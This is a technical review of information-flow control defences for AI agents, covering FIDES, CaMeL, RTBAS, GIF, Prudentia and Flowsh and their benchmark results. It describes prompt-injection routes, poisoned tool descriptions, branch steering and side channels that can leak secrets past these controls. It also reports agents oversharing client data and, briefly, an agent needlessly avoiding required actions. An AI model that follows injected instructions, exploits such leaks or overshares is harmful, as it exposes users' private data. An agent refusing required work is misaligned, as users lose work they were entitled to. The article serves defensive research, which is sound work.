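FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, applies information-flow control (IFC) to AI agents. Every piece of data carries a label that records how far it can be trusted and who may read it, and a program allows a tool call only if the labels satisfy a fixed policy. IFC relies on where the data came from, whereas a guardrail reads the tool call and estimates whether it is harmful.

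With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped all the prompt injections in a widely used benchmark, but it completed only about 61 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent using the same model. Much of the gap arises because a language model mixes everything it reads, so restrictive labels spread to everything it writes. Several other systems try to limit this spread, but some weaken the guarantee in doing so.

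### Labels and how they combine

FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025) arranges security labels in a lattice, as Dorothy Denning proposed in 1976. A lattice is a set of labels with an order, written ⊑, which here runs from less to more restrictive. Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Anything derived from two pieces of data receives the join of their labels.

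An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the join of two labels is untrusted if either one is. A confidentiality label can be just public or secret, but FIDES can also use the set of people allowed to read the data. The join of two such sets is their intersection, because anyone who reads the combined data must be allowed to read both sources.

Suppose Ana and Ben are advisers at the mortgage firm and Chen is the outside broker. Ana asks the assistant to summarise a message about an appointment together with a client's file:

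| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Trusted | Ana, Ben, Chen |
| Client's file | Trusted | Ana, Ben |
| Summary of both | Trusted | {Ana, Ben, Chen} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben} |

The assistant may send the summary to Ben, but a policy that respects the readers' label blocks it from being sent to Chen. The check only compares names, so it works without recognising that a sentence is about the client's health. It would work equally well on a scanned letter or encoded text that a guardrail could not interpret. But because the label depends on what went into the summary and not on what the summary says, the check would also block a summary that contained nothing from the file except the appointment time.

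### Two policies for tool calls

A tool call has one label for the decision to make it and another for each argument. The decision's label is normally that of everything the model had read when it proposed the call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state the general rule. If the decision has label ℓ, the arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, and the policy sets limits π and π₁ to πₙ, the call passes only if

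ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *i*.

Two policies cover most practical cases. "Permitted flow" applies to tools that send data, and requires every recipient to be allowed to read that data. "Trusted action" applies to consequential tools, such as those that make payments, and requires the decision to call the tool to come from a trusted context. A stricter version also requires the call's arguments to be trusted.

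Now suppose the assistant also reads a public web page about interest rates before it writes the summary. Everybody may read the page, so the summary's readers are still Ana and Ben. But a stranger could have written the page, so the summary and every later decision become untrusted:

| Proposed call | Permitted flow | Trusted action |
|---|---|---|
| Send to Ben, before reading the web page | Passes | Passes |
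| Send to Chen, before reading the web page | Fails | Passes |
| Send to Ben, after reading the web page | Passes | Fails |
| Send to Chen, after reading the web page | Fails | Fails |

Under permitted flow, a prompt injection on the page can still cause a message to Ben, but the harm is limited because Ben is allowed to read everything in the message. Trusted action prevents the page from causing the message. It would also block a payment at that point, even if Ana had asked for it and the page were harmless.

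A developer can require a call to pass both policies or only one. Accepting a call that passes either policy allows limited declassification, the deliberate relaxation of a confidentiality label. The assistant could then send the message to Chen before reading the web page but not afterwards. Costa and colleagues reason that a decision made in a trusted context can be assumed intentional. In their tests, they applied this permissive rule to sending e-mail and creating calendar events.

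That assumption is doubtful for agents that overshare without being attacked. If the firm labelled its client files as trusted, the assistant could mention Dana Reyes's depression in an invitation unprompted, and the permissive rule would allow the invitation. AgentLeak and the later benchmarks found that agents often make this kind of mistake. To protect against it, a firm has to enforce permitted flow even when the context is trusted, and then ask Ana whenever she does want to share something with Chen.

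### How FIDES carries out a task

The simplest way to add labels to an agent is to keep one label for the whole conversation. The agent joins each tool result's label with the conversation's, so a single untrusted e-mail makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES avoids much of this by hiding restricted data from its planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next step using a language model.

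For example, Ana might write: "If the client's letter asks for a meeting, book one with Ben." The letter comes from outside the firm, and only Ana and Ben may read it. FIDES could proceed as follows:

1. The planner calls `read_file`. The tool returns the letter with the labels "untrusted" and "readable by Ana and Ben".
2. FIDES compares these labels with the conversation's. Because they are more restrictive, it stores the letter in a variable, `#letter`, and shows the planner's model only the variable's name. If a tool returns several fields, FIDES can hide some and leave the others visible.
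3. The planner sends `#letter` to a separate model with the question "Does the client ask for a meeting?" and requires the answer yes or no. This "quarantined" model has no tools, and FIDES stores its answer in another variable, `#request`.
4. The planner inspects `#request` and learns that the answer is yes.
5. The planner asks the quarantined model for the time of the meeting, which goes into `#time`.
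6. The planner proposes a call to `book_meeting` with Ben as the attendee and `#time` as the time. FIDES replaces the variable with its contents, checks all the labels against the policy and runs the call only if it passes.

The answer in step 4 is still untrusted, because a malicious letter could have caused it. FIDES therefore adds the data's type to its label. Types also form a lattice, from yes/no answers through choices from a fixed list to free text. A yes/no answer conveys at most one bit, so the letter could cause an unwanted booking with Ben but could not make the planner e-mail a stranger. The policy can therefore let a consequential decision depend on such an answer. This is a form of endorsement, which means deliberately raising the integrity of data.

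The planner could also inspect the whole letter, but the conversation would then become untrusted and the policy would refuse many later tool calls. Even if the planner doesn't inspect it, the letter can mislead the quarantined model into returning the wrong time or an empty summary. FIDES limits where those results can go but does not check that they are correct. CaMeL, covered in the next section, similarly divides the work between two models but tracks the data through a program.

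### Explicit secrecy and implicit flows

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. This property requires that, if the agent makes the same tool calls, changing the secret data changes nothing that an outsider can see. Formally, let *g* be the combined effect on stored data of the tool calls that an agent made in one run, and let *d*₁ be the data at the start. For any other data *d*₂ that agrees with *d*₁ on everything public, *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must also agree on everything public.

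The condition "if the agent takes the same steps" excludes implicit flows, in which the choice of steps reveals the secret. Suppose the assistant calls an outside insurance service only when a file mentions an illness, and the call contains no client data. The service's owner can still infer that some client is ill. Explicit secrecy permits this because no secret appears in an argument. It also ignores what an outsider could learn from timing or the size of network messages.

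A stronger property, noninterference, covers implicit flows by requiring that secrets have no effect on anything public, including which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read secret data. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, also do not enforce noninterference.

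*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that ignoring control flow is a poor compromise for agents. The approach is weakest where data and instructions are interchangeable, as they are in a language model, and an attacker may be able to leak data efficiently through the agent's choice of steps. The paper describes a small programming language for agents and proves that every agent written in it satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference.

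*SPA* (2026) covers one kind of implicit flow by checking a complete plan before it runs. The checker keeps an extra label, the program-counter label (pc), which tracks the data that determined whether the agent reached each step. Inside a branch that depends on a condition *p*, this label changes from pc to pc ⊔ λ(*p*), where λ(*p*) is the label of the data in the condition. The call to the insurance service would therefore inherit the file's confidentiality label, and the checker would reject the call. This method needs a written plan whose branches the checker can examine, but an agent in an ordinary loop chooses each step as it goes.

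The guarantee also depends on what the developer declares trusted. FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description from an MCP server would enter the conversation with a trusted label and could direct the agent as if Ana had written it. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude tool poisoning from the attacks FIDES is meant to stop. A firm that uses FIDES with outside servers still needs to review and pin those servers' tool definitions.

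### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests agents in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues used its 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack tasks, in which a tool result contains a prompt injection.

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks alone were therefore enough for security in this test, and FIDES's variables mainly help by letting an agent still do useful work when the checks are on. These counts come from a manual review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, but the researchers excluded them. Across all the planners, they excluded calls that the policy had blocked, actions that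 it allowed, and attacks that only changed the wording of an answer.

The labels in this test were close to ideal because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A firm does not know in advance which fields attacks will use, and if it wrongly labels a field as trusted, an attack through that field can pass every check. The result is good evidence that the checks work with correct labels, but it does not show how often a firm's labels would be correct.

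Task completion is harder to preserve. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, when there was no attack. The averages weight the four settings equally.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| Basic, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
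| FIDES, no checks | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

With policy checks on, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES lowers task completion by only 6.3 percent compared with a basic agent, but that figure applies with the checks off. A firm that wants the guarantee has to turn them on, and the loss is then about 23 points.

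Some of this loss is unavoidable under the policies. Some tasks are "data dependent", which means that the correct calls or final answer depend on what the data contains. These make up about 43 percent of the Slack tasks and 44 percent of the banking tasks, but only 5 percent of the workspace tasks and 10 percent of the travel tasks. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted-action policy is meant to prevent. FIDES can handle some data-dependent tasks with yes/no questions, but the experiments did not use constrained decoding, which forces the quarantined model to answer in the required format.

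Other failures came from the model. GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls, and FIDES with checks averaged only 50 percent when using it. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It changed the password because one amount was large, without reading the hidden description of the payment. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the change broke no policy, but a user might not want an agent to guess like this.

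### When labels spread to everything

The main objection to IFC for agents is that language models mix their inputs. In an ordinary program, a developer can often see that a result depends on one variable and not on another, but in a language model any input token may influence any output token, as Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls propagating labels through models an open problem, and says that for now one can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

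Labels can then only become more restrictive as a run continues. If an agent reads *n* sources with reader sets *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, only the readers in *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ may read its output. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to answer his e-mail. One message, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who may not see them. Once the agent has read both, only Alex may read what it writes, since {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

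This correctly stops the agent from sending the sales figures to Marco. But under the same rule, the agent could not thank Priya for her message without asking Alex first, even if the reply contained nothing from Marco's message. After reading a morning's e-mail, the agent would need approval for every reply. In the AgentDojo results, the basic agent's average fell from 84 to 44 percent, which gives a rough idea of how much the rule limits the agent.

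*APPA* (2026) limits this spread by keeping a separate label for each trajectory, or line of work, within a larger tree of tasks. If the agent answered Priya and Marco in separate trajectories, neither reply would need to inherit the other message's restrictions. This does not help when a single answer has to draw on both messages.

### Tracking only the inputs that matter

Another approach, used by Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, is to find out which inputs influenced the output and keep only their labels. In an agent setting, their label propagator did better than a baseline that asked the model to predict the label of its own output in more than 85 percent of cases. This figure does not measure how many of the labels were right.

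The method finds a smaller set of inputs that produces a similar response. The model then writes its response from that set alone, so the dropped inputs cannot affect the wording. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, object that the search needs many extra model calls, which they estimate at 16 to 64 for a typical lattice of four to six levels.

RTBAS replaces the search with a "screener", which examines the whole conversation and selects the parts that the next step needs. RTBAS joins the labels of those parts and removes everything with a label more restrictive than the joined label before the model chooses its next step. If the screener selected only Priya's message for a reply to her, RTBAS would remove Marco's message and the reply could go to Priya. Mistakes by the screener reduce usefulness without breaking the policy. For example, if the screener left out something the task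 needed, the agent might fail, but it could not leak data it had never received.

Zhong and colleagues tested one screener that uses a language model to name the relevant parts and another that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly a model's output depends on each part of its input. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS blocked every attack that violated its policy. The 2 percent loss in task completion reported in the abstract is for agents under attack, when the unprotected agent also failed more often. Without an attack, the losses were 10 percent with the language model and 7.4 percent with attention scores. In the Slack setting, completion fell to 22 and 33 percent, because many of the tasks involve acting on content from untrusted websites.

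The researchers also wrote 37 test cases about private data in shopping, payments and flight booking:

| Method | Unnecessary requests for approval | Missed requests for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| Remove all private data | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
| RTBAS, language model | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| RTBAS, attention scores | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

RTBAS clearly interrupts users less than an agent that asks about every call, although 37 cases are too few to rank its two screeners. Compared with no protection, the language-model screener roughly doubled the average time and price of a banking task, from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds and from 1.5 to 3.2 cents.

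### Measuring how much information flows

Štorek and colleagues propose geometric information flow (GIF), which measures how strongly each input influences the model's output. A model represents every token as a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF estimates how much small random changes to the embeddings of one passage would shift the model's probabilities for the next token. If the shift is large, the output reveals a lot about the passage.

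For changes of variance τ, the measure is

GIF = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ),

where each λᵢ is the sensitivity of the output to change in one direction. The researchers proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that the true information flow is at most this value plus an error that becomes negligible relative to τ as τ approaches zero. In their example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the remaining text.

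The proof is only "locally sound", because it concerns tiny changes around one particular prompt. It does not bound what an observer could learn by comparing the output with what the model would have written about a completely different secret. Computing GIF exactly is also too slow for whole agent runs, so the working system estimates it, highlights the most influential passages, and asks a language model whether to allow the call. The model's judgement can be wrong, and FIDES was designed to avoid depending on such judgements.

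GIF's rankings are nevertheless better than those from attention scores. Štorek and colleagues compared it with their own version of RTBAS's attention method on runs from six models. They measured AUROC, the chance that a run with a violation scores higher than a run without one. Guessing gives 0.5. With the 50 most influential tokens, GIF scored 0.91 on AgentDojo and the attention method scored 0.84. On AgentDAM, a benchmark for private data, the scores were 0.75 and 0.57. GIF is considerably better at finding injected instructions than private data, even though the scoring assumed perfect knowledge of which tokens were private.

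It can also make checking cheaper. A small model given only GIF's top three passages matched GPT-5.5 on the two prompt-injection benchmarks at less than an eightieth of the cost. The agent's own model does not need to be inspectable, because a model with 0.6 billion parameters could estimate the flows in runs by a model 200 times larger with almost no loss of accuracy.

But better rankings don't make GIF safer than RTBAS. If RTBAS's screener underestimates a passage's influence, RTBAS removes the passage and the agent loses that information. GIF leaves the whole conversation in place, so if it underestimates the influence of a malicious passage, the harmful call may go ahead. A system could use GIF to choose what RTBAS removes, but Štorek and colleagues did not test this.

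### Planning around the labels

Kolluri and colleagues accept that labels spread and try to plan around them. They also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to IFC because the baseline was an unprotected agent that acts without any approval, while many agents in use ask a person to approve every consequential action. They therefore count how many approvals an agent needs and how many tasks it completes without any.

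The agent Prudentia is built on FIDES but tells the planner's model about the labels and policies. Before revealing a hidden variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the data. If an e-mail contains ten tasks, the user can mark the e-mail as trusted once instead of approving ten calls.

The table shows results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The approval counts are totals over all the tasks each agent completed successfully.

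| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks about every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic, with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Labels more than double the work an agent can finish alone at a firm that would otherwise require approval for every consequential call. The earlier loss of 23 points matters more to a firm that would let an unprotected agent run freely. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES also depends on the model. With o3-mini, Prudentia saved few approvals. With o4-mini, it cut them from 36.8 to 19.2 but completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2 percent vs. 75.7 percent).

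On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, Prudentia blocked all attacks and needed no approvals in 84 test cases. The attacks diverted a basic agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and website. But WASP's ordinary tasks are easy for this method because they just involve posting a comment or upvoting a post, which the agent can do without reading what strangers have written.

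Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve harmless requests and reject harmful ones, so their experiments do not measure the risk of mistaken endorsement. If a user endorses an e-mail without noticing a malicious instruction in it, the instruction becomes trusted and can cause any number of later tool calls. Approving calls one by one is slower but gives the user another chance to notice the instruction each time. The researchers left out the equivalent request for declassification because whether private data may be shared usually depends on the recipient and purpose.

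### What Microsoft has put into use

Developers can try FIDES in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, though it is still an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it on 20 May as part of version 1.3.0. This version uses three levels of confidentiality (public, private and user identity) instead of lists of readers, so these labels alone could not distinguish Ben from Chen. Once untrusted content enters the conversation, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that content. To reduce this problem, the framework hides untrusted results in variables by default.

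Developers have to label their own data sources, and Microsoft's accounts of what happens if they forget are inconsistent. The May announcement says that the framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation says that unlabelled tool output is untrusted and public by default, so that a forgotten label "fails closed rather than open". That is true only for integrity. Both defaults treat unlabelled data as public, so if the mortgage firm forgot to label its client files, the framework would not stop the assistant from sending them to anyone.

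Microsoft also worked with GitHub, its software-hosting subsidiary, on labels for MCP. If a user turns the feature on, GitHub's MCP server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, can use these labels if an experimental setting is turned on, but it enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools and not yet for other MCP servers.

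For other servers, Microsoft has published an open-source gateway that adds labels to tool calls and results in MCP's `_meta` field. The gateway can use lists of readers, and a policy can treat a displayed link to an unapproved host as a public channel. For each tool, a developer has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. The developer also has to update this work whenever the tool changes.

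Microsoft suggests deriving policies from a tool's existing annotations, for example by always allowing a tool marked as read-only and closed to the outside world. This would save a lot of work with servers that the firm already trusts, but annotations from an unknown server are only unverified hints.

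## CaMeL and Flowsh: tracking data through programs and shell commands

FIDES lets its planner choose one step at a time and checks the labels before each tool call. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, makes the planner write the whole task as a short program before any model reads outside data. An interpreter then runs the program and records where every value came from. This works for tools whose arguments have known roles, such as a recipient or a date. Tracking data is much harder when a tool's only argument is free text that is itself a program, such as a shell command, which makes the operating system run other programs. Flowsh, which a mostly Microsoft team published in November 2026, tracks the files and websites that a command actually uses.

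With their policies on, CaMeL and Flowsh stopped every attack in recent tests, but they also blocked legitimate work. In an independent test, CaMeL completed 37.5 percent of banking tasks with its policies on and about 69 percent with them off. Flowsh completed 88 percent of a set of office tasks when a user could approve blocked actions, and 59 percent when nobody could.

### Planning before reading

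CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023. As in FIDES, a quarantined model without tools reads outside data. A separate privileged model plans the task and can call tools, but never receives that data. The CaMeL paper identified a flaw in this design, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. An instruction hidden in the data can still make the quarantined model return a wrong answer. If a user wants a document sent to an address in meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can substitute another address, and the privileged model's plan will send the document there.

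CaMeL therefore tracks the data as well as protecting the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model writes its plan in a restricted version of Python. The interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. CaMeL calls this tag a capability. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

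Suppose Ana gives the mortgage firm's assistant the name of a client's letter and asks it to send a summary to the broker mentioned there. The privileged model might write this invented, simplified program:

```python
letter = read_file("clients/reyes_letter.pdf")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the broker's e-mail address.", letter, output=EmailAddress)
summary = ask_quarantined_model(
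    "Summarise what the client wants.", letter, output=str)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Refinancing", body=summary)
```

The interpreter would record these tags:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `letter` | The client's letter (untrusted) | Ana, Ben |
| `address` | `letter`, so also untrusted | Ana, Ben |
| `summary` | `letter`, so also untrusted | Ana, Ben |
| `"Refinancing"` | The program (trusted) | Anyone |

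Suppose the firm's policy for `send_email` requires that the recipient's address be trusted and that the recipient be allowed to read the message. The call fails both requirements, so the interpreter blocks it or asks Ana to approve it. An instruction hidden in the letter could change the address or the summary, but it could not add another tool call, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the interpreter opened the letter.

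The design also limits oversharing when there is no attack. The privileged model cannot mention Dana Reyes's depression in the subject line because it has never read about it. The summary might mention it, but the policy blocks the e-mail either way. If the summary does mention it and Ana approves the e-mail without reading the summary, the broker will still learn of the illness.

Willison points out another privacy benefit. The company that hosts the privileged model receives only the user's request, and a firm could run a smaller quarantined model on its own computers.

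### The difficulty of planning blind

A model that plans before reading any tool results needs a description of each result's format in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can work out the format after calling the tool. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add such a description to every tool in two benchmarks before CaMeL could perform reasonably. CaMeL's developers had also added these descriptions. An MCP server can supply them in its optional output schema.

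The planner also has to anticipate every situation that calls for a different step. This is especially hard for agents that operate a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL for such agents by having the planner write a branch for each likely event, such as a cookie banner appearing. The resulting programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the adapted system kept at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models working normally.

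Text on the screen cannot add a step to these programs, but it can influence which branch runs. For example, a fake cookie banner could make the program click on an advertisement. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Data policies do little to prevent it, because a click on screen coordinates has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

Software can, however, check a complete program before it runs. CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the order of events, such as "record the client's consent before sending any document". CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the program into a set of possible states and searches them for a path that breaks such a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which can repair the program before any tool is called. The method simplifies loops,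 so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

### CaMeL's results

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67 percent on AgentDojo. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a later, independent test on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks, with three runs of each:

| Model | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 runs (67%) | 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 runs (71%) | 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) |

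The 37.5 percent figure has a margin of error of about 27 points because there were so few tasks. Many of the banking tasks are also data dependent, which makes them hard for this kind of system. But CaMeL did no better in a separate test on the Slack tasks, where it completed 7 of 21 with its policies on.

Planning without seeing tool outputs reduces task completion even when no policies are enforced. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Averaged over five models, its completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected system. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. Better models may reduce this loss further.

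In the banking test, no completed attack run succeeded against CaMeL with the policies on, and only 5 of 622 succeeded with them off. *The LLMbda Calculus* offers an explanation. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack, 97 need a tool call that a program for the user's task would not normally contain, so planning first is usually enough to defeat these attacks. In the other 47, the program already contains a call that the attacker could exploit, so the policies matter more.

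In two of the five successful attacks, the task told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools ran, which planning first is meant to prevent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested attacks on systems of several agents, where CaMeL without policies reduced the attacks' average success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. But GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark cannot measure how much CaMeL would help that model against a more determined attacker.

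### Where CaMeL's tracking stops

CaMeL tracks data only inside the program. If a program fails, an ordinary loop outside the interpreter prompts the privileged model to write another, and the failure may have depended on private data. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, the CaMeL paper acknowledges this leak, and CaMeL censors error messages to limit it, but without a formal guarantee. Each attempt can reveal one bit by succeeding or failing, so enough attempts could reveal a whole secret.

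*The LLMbda Calculus* also reports gaps inside the interpreter. In one, an untrusted value became trusted when the program inserted it into a fixed sentence. In another, the program changes a value only if some private condition is true. The interpreter can label the change, but it doesn't label the value if it stays the same, even though that reveals the condition was false.

Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, describe three more side channels: how many times a loop runs, whether an error occurs and how long a step takes. For example, if a program contacts an outside website once for each payment a client has missed, the number of contacts reveals the number of missed payments. They suggest limiting such loops, handling errors as ordinary results and making sensitive steps take a constant time. Constant timing would make each of those steps as slow as its slowest case.

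The CaMeL paper also acknowledges, in a passage that Willison quotes, that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that frequent requests for approval may tire them into agreeing to everything.

CaMeL's protection also has a gap when one CaMeL agent calls another. Suppose the mortgage firm's coordinator includes a summary of Dana Reyes's letter in a message to the scheduling agent. The scheduling agent treats the whole message as a request from its user, so text derived from the letter reaches its privileged model as a trusted instruction. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues crossed between agents in this way.

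Multi-CaMeL, a repaired version of CaMeL, sends instructions and data in separate arguments and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool output. It stopped all the attacks in the benchmark. On AssetOpsBench, its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's.

### When the argument is a program

Multi-CaMeL works because a developer can divide the message into an instruction and its data. A shell tool usually accepts both in a single string, as in this invented call:

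```json
{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "./prepare_report.sh"}}
```

The command runs a script, but the argument does not show which files the script opens, which websites it contacts or which other programs it starts. Those actions may depend on conditions when the script runs. A policy for `send_email` can check the recipient, but a policy for this command would have only the script's name to check.

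There are two common alternatives to analysing commands. The agent can ask the user to approve each command, but *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that users of the company's coding agent approve about 93 percent of such requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The agent can also run commands in a sandbox that allows access only to listed files and websites, but a listed website can still receive client data in a web address, as a permitted image host can.

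Flowsh instead runs the command under observation and withholds its effects until it has checked them:

1. The agent sends the command with a label for everything its model has read so far. The command starts with this label, since the model may have copied any of that material into the command's text.
2. Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox that connects to the outside only through monitored files and network traffic. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file that the command opens, and a proxy handles every network connection.
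3. Flowsh joins the labels of these files and websites to the command's label. All the processes that the command starts share this one label.
4. The proxy checks the current label before it forwards each network request. It blocks a request that breaks the policy, and the agent can then ask the user to allow the connection when it runs another command.
5. Changes to files go into a temporary layer. When the command ends, Flowsh checks them against the final label and either applies them or asks the user to accept or reject them all together.
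6. Flowsh gives the final label to the command's printed output and to every file it changed. It stores file labels with the files themselves, so they survive a restart.

If the command opens files *F* and contacts websites *E*, its final label is

ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(*f*) ⊔ ⨆ ℓ(*e*), for all *f* in *F* and *e* in *E*.

If the agent inserts hidden variables into the command, Flowsh joins their labels as well.

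Suppose `prepare_report.sh` downloads public interest rates, reads Dana Reyes's letter and writes a report. It then contacts the rates website again. Under the policy that Kim and colleagues tested, Flowsh would handle it as follows:

| Event | Command's label afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Command starts | Trusted, public | |
| Contacts rates website | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Opens client's letter | Untrusted, readable by Ana and Ben | |
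| Contacts rates website again | Unchanged | Blocked |
| Writes report in working folder | Unchanged | Allowed |

Flowsh does not track data inside the script, so it blocks the second request even if that request contains nothing about the client. The report also inherits the final label, so the same restrictions will apply if another session opens it a month later.

Like FIDES's permissive rule, the policy allows any network request while the label is still trusted, even if the command has read secret data. Kim and colleagues note that a firm could remove this exception but would probably get more requests for approval.

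### Tests of Flowsh

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of shell work. They ran each task three times. They compared Flowsh with three sandboxes and with a simple form of IFC that requests approval for every shell command. The lax sandbox allows everything, the standard one resembles the settings of Anthropic's coding agent, and the strict one blocks all file changes and nearly all websites. In the first set of runs, a simulated user approved every harmless action and rejected every attack:

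| Defence | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Simple IFC | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Flowsh completed 8 to 10 percentage points fewer tasks than the lax sandbox but greatly reduced the number of approvals. Kim and colleagues did not test whether real users make better decisions when they receive fewer approval requests.

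The Flowsh paper also reports tests in which nobody could approve the agents' actions. The attack tests assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model's output as soon as the model read a malicious instruction, so the results do not depend on how well the model resists. Flowsh stopped all 40 attack runs, while all 51 succeeded in the lax sandbox. But with Flowsh, the agents completed only 58.8 percent of the office tasks without approvals.

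The standard sandbox completed 76.5 percent under the same conditions and stopped 36 of 39 attack runs. All three failures came from a single attack, so Flowsh's measured security advantage is small. The test probably understates this advantage, because its data-theft attacks sent files to the attacker's server rather than to a permitted site such as GitHub.

Without approvals, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but just 6 of the 27 that used both untrusted and confidential data. When a user could give approvals, it completed 21 of those 27, with about 2.5 approvals per completed task. The mortgage firm would often need to use both untrusted and confidential data, because its clients' letters are confidential and come from outside the firm.

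With approvals available, 86 Terminal-Bench runs failed under Flowsh. Flowsh probably did not cause 44 of these failures, because the lax sandbox never completed those tasks either. Another 21 runs needed a background process, such as a server, to keep running after the command had finished. Flowsh ends all of a command's processes when the command ends. This closes a gap that Toyoda and colleagues found in controls inside the agent's software, but it makes some ordinary programming work impossible.

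Other losses came from the agent's own caution. In all six failed office runs with approvals available, the agent avoided an action that the task required. For instance, it did not open a link in an untrusted bug report.

A shell call took 0.4 to 1 second in Flowsh, compared with less than 0.1 second in the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17 to 34 percent longer and used 17 to 55 percent more tokens. Flowsh also does not support communication between processes from different commands, or some network protocols, including the newest version of HTTP.

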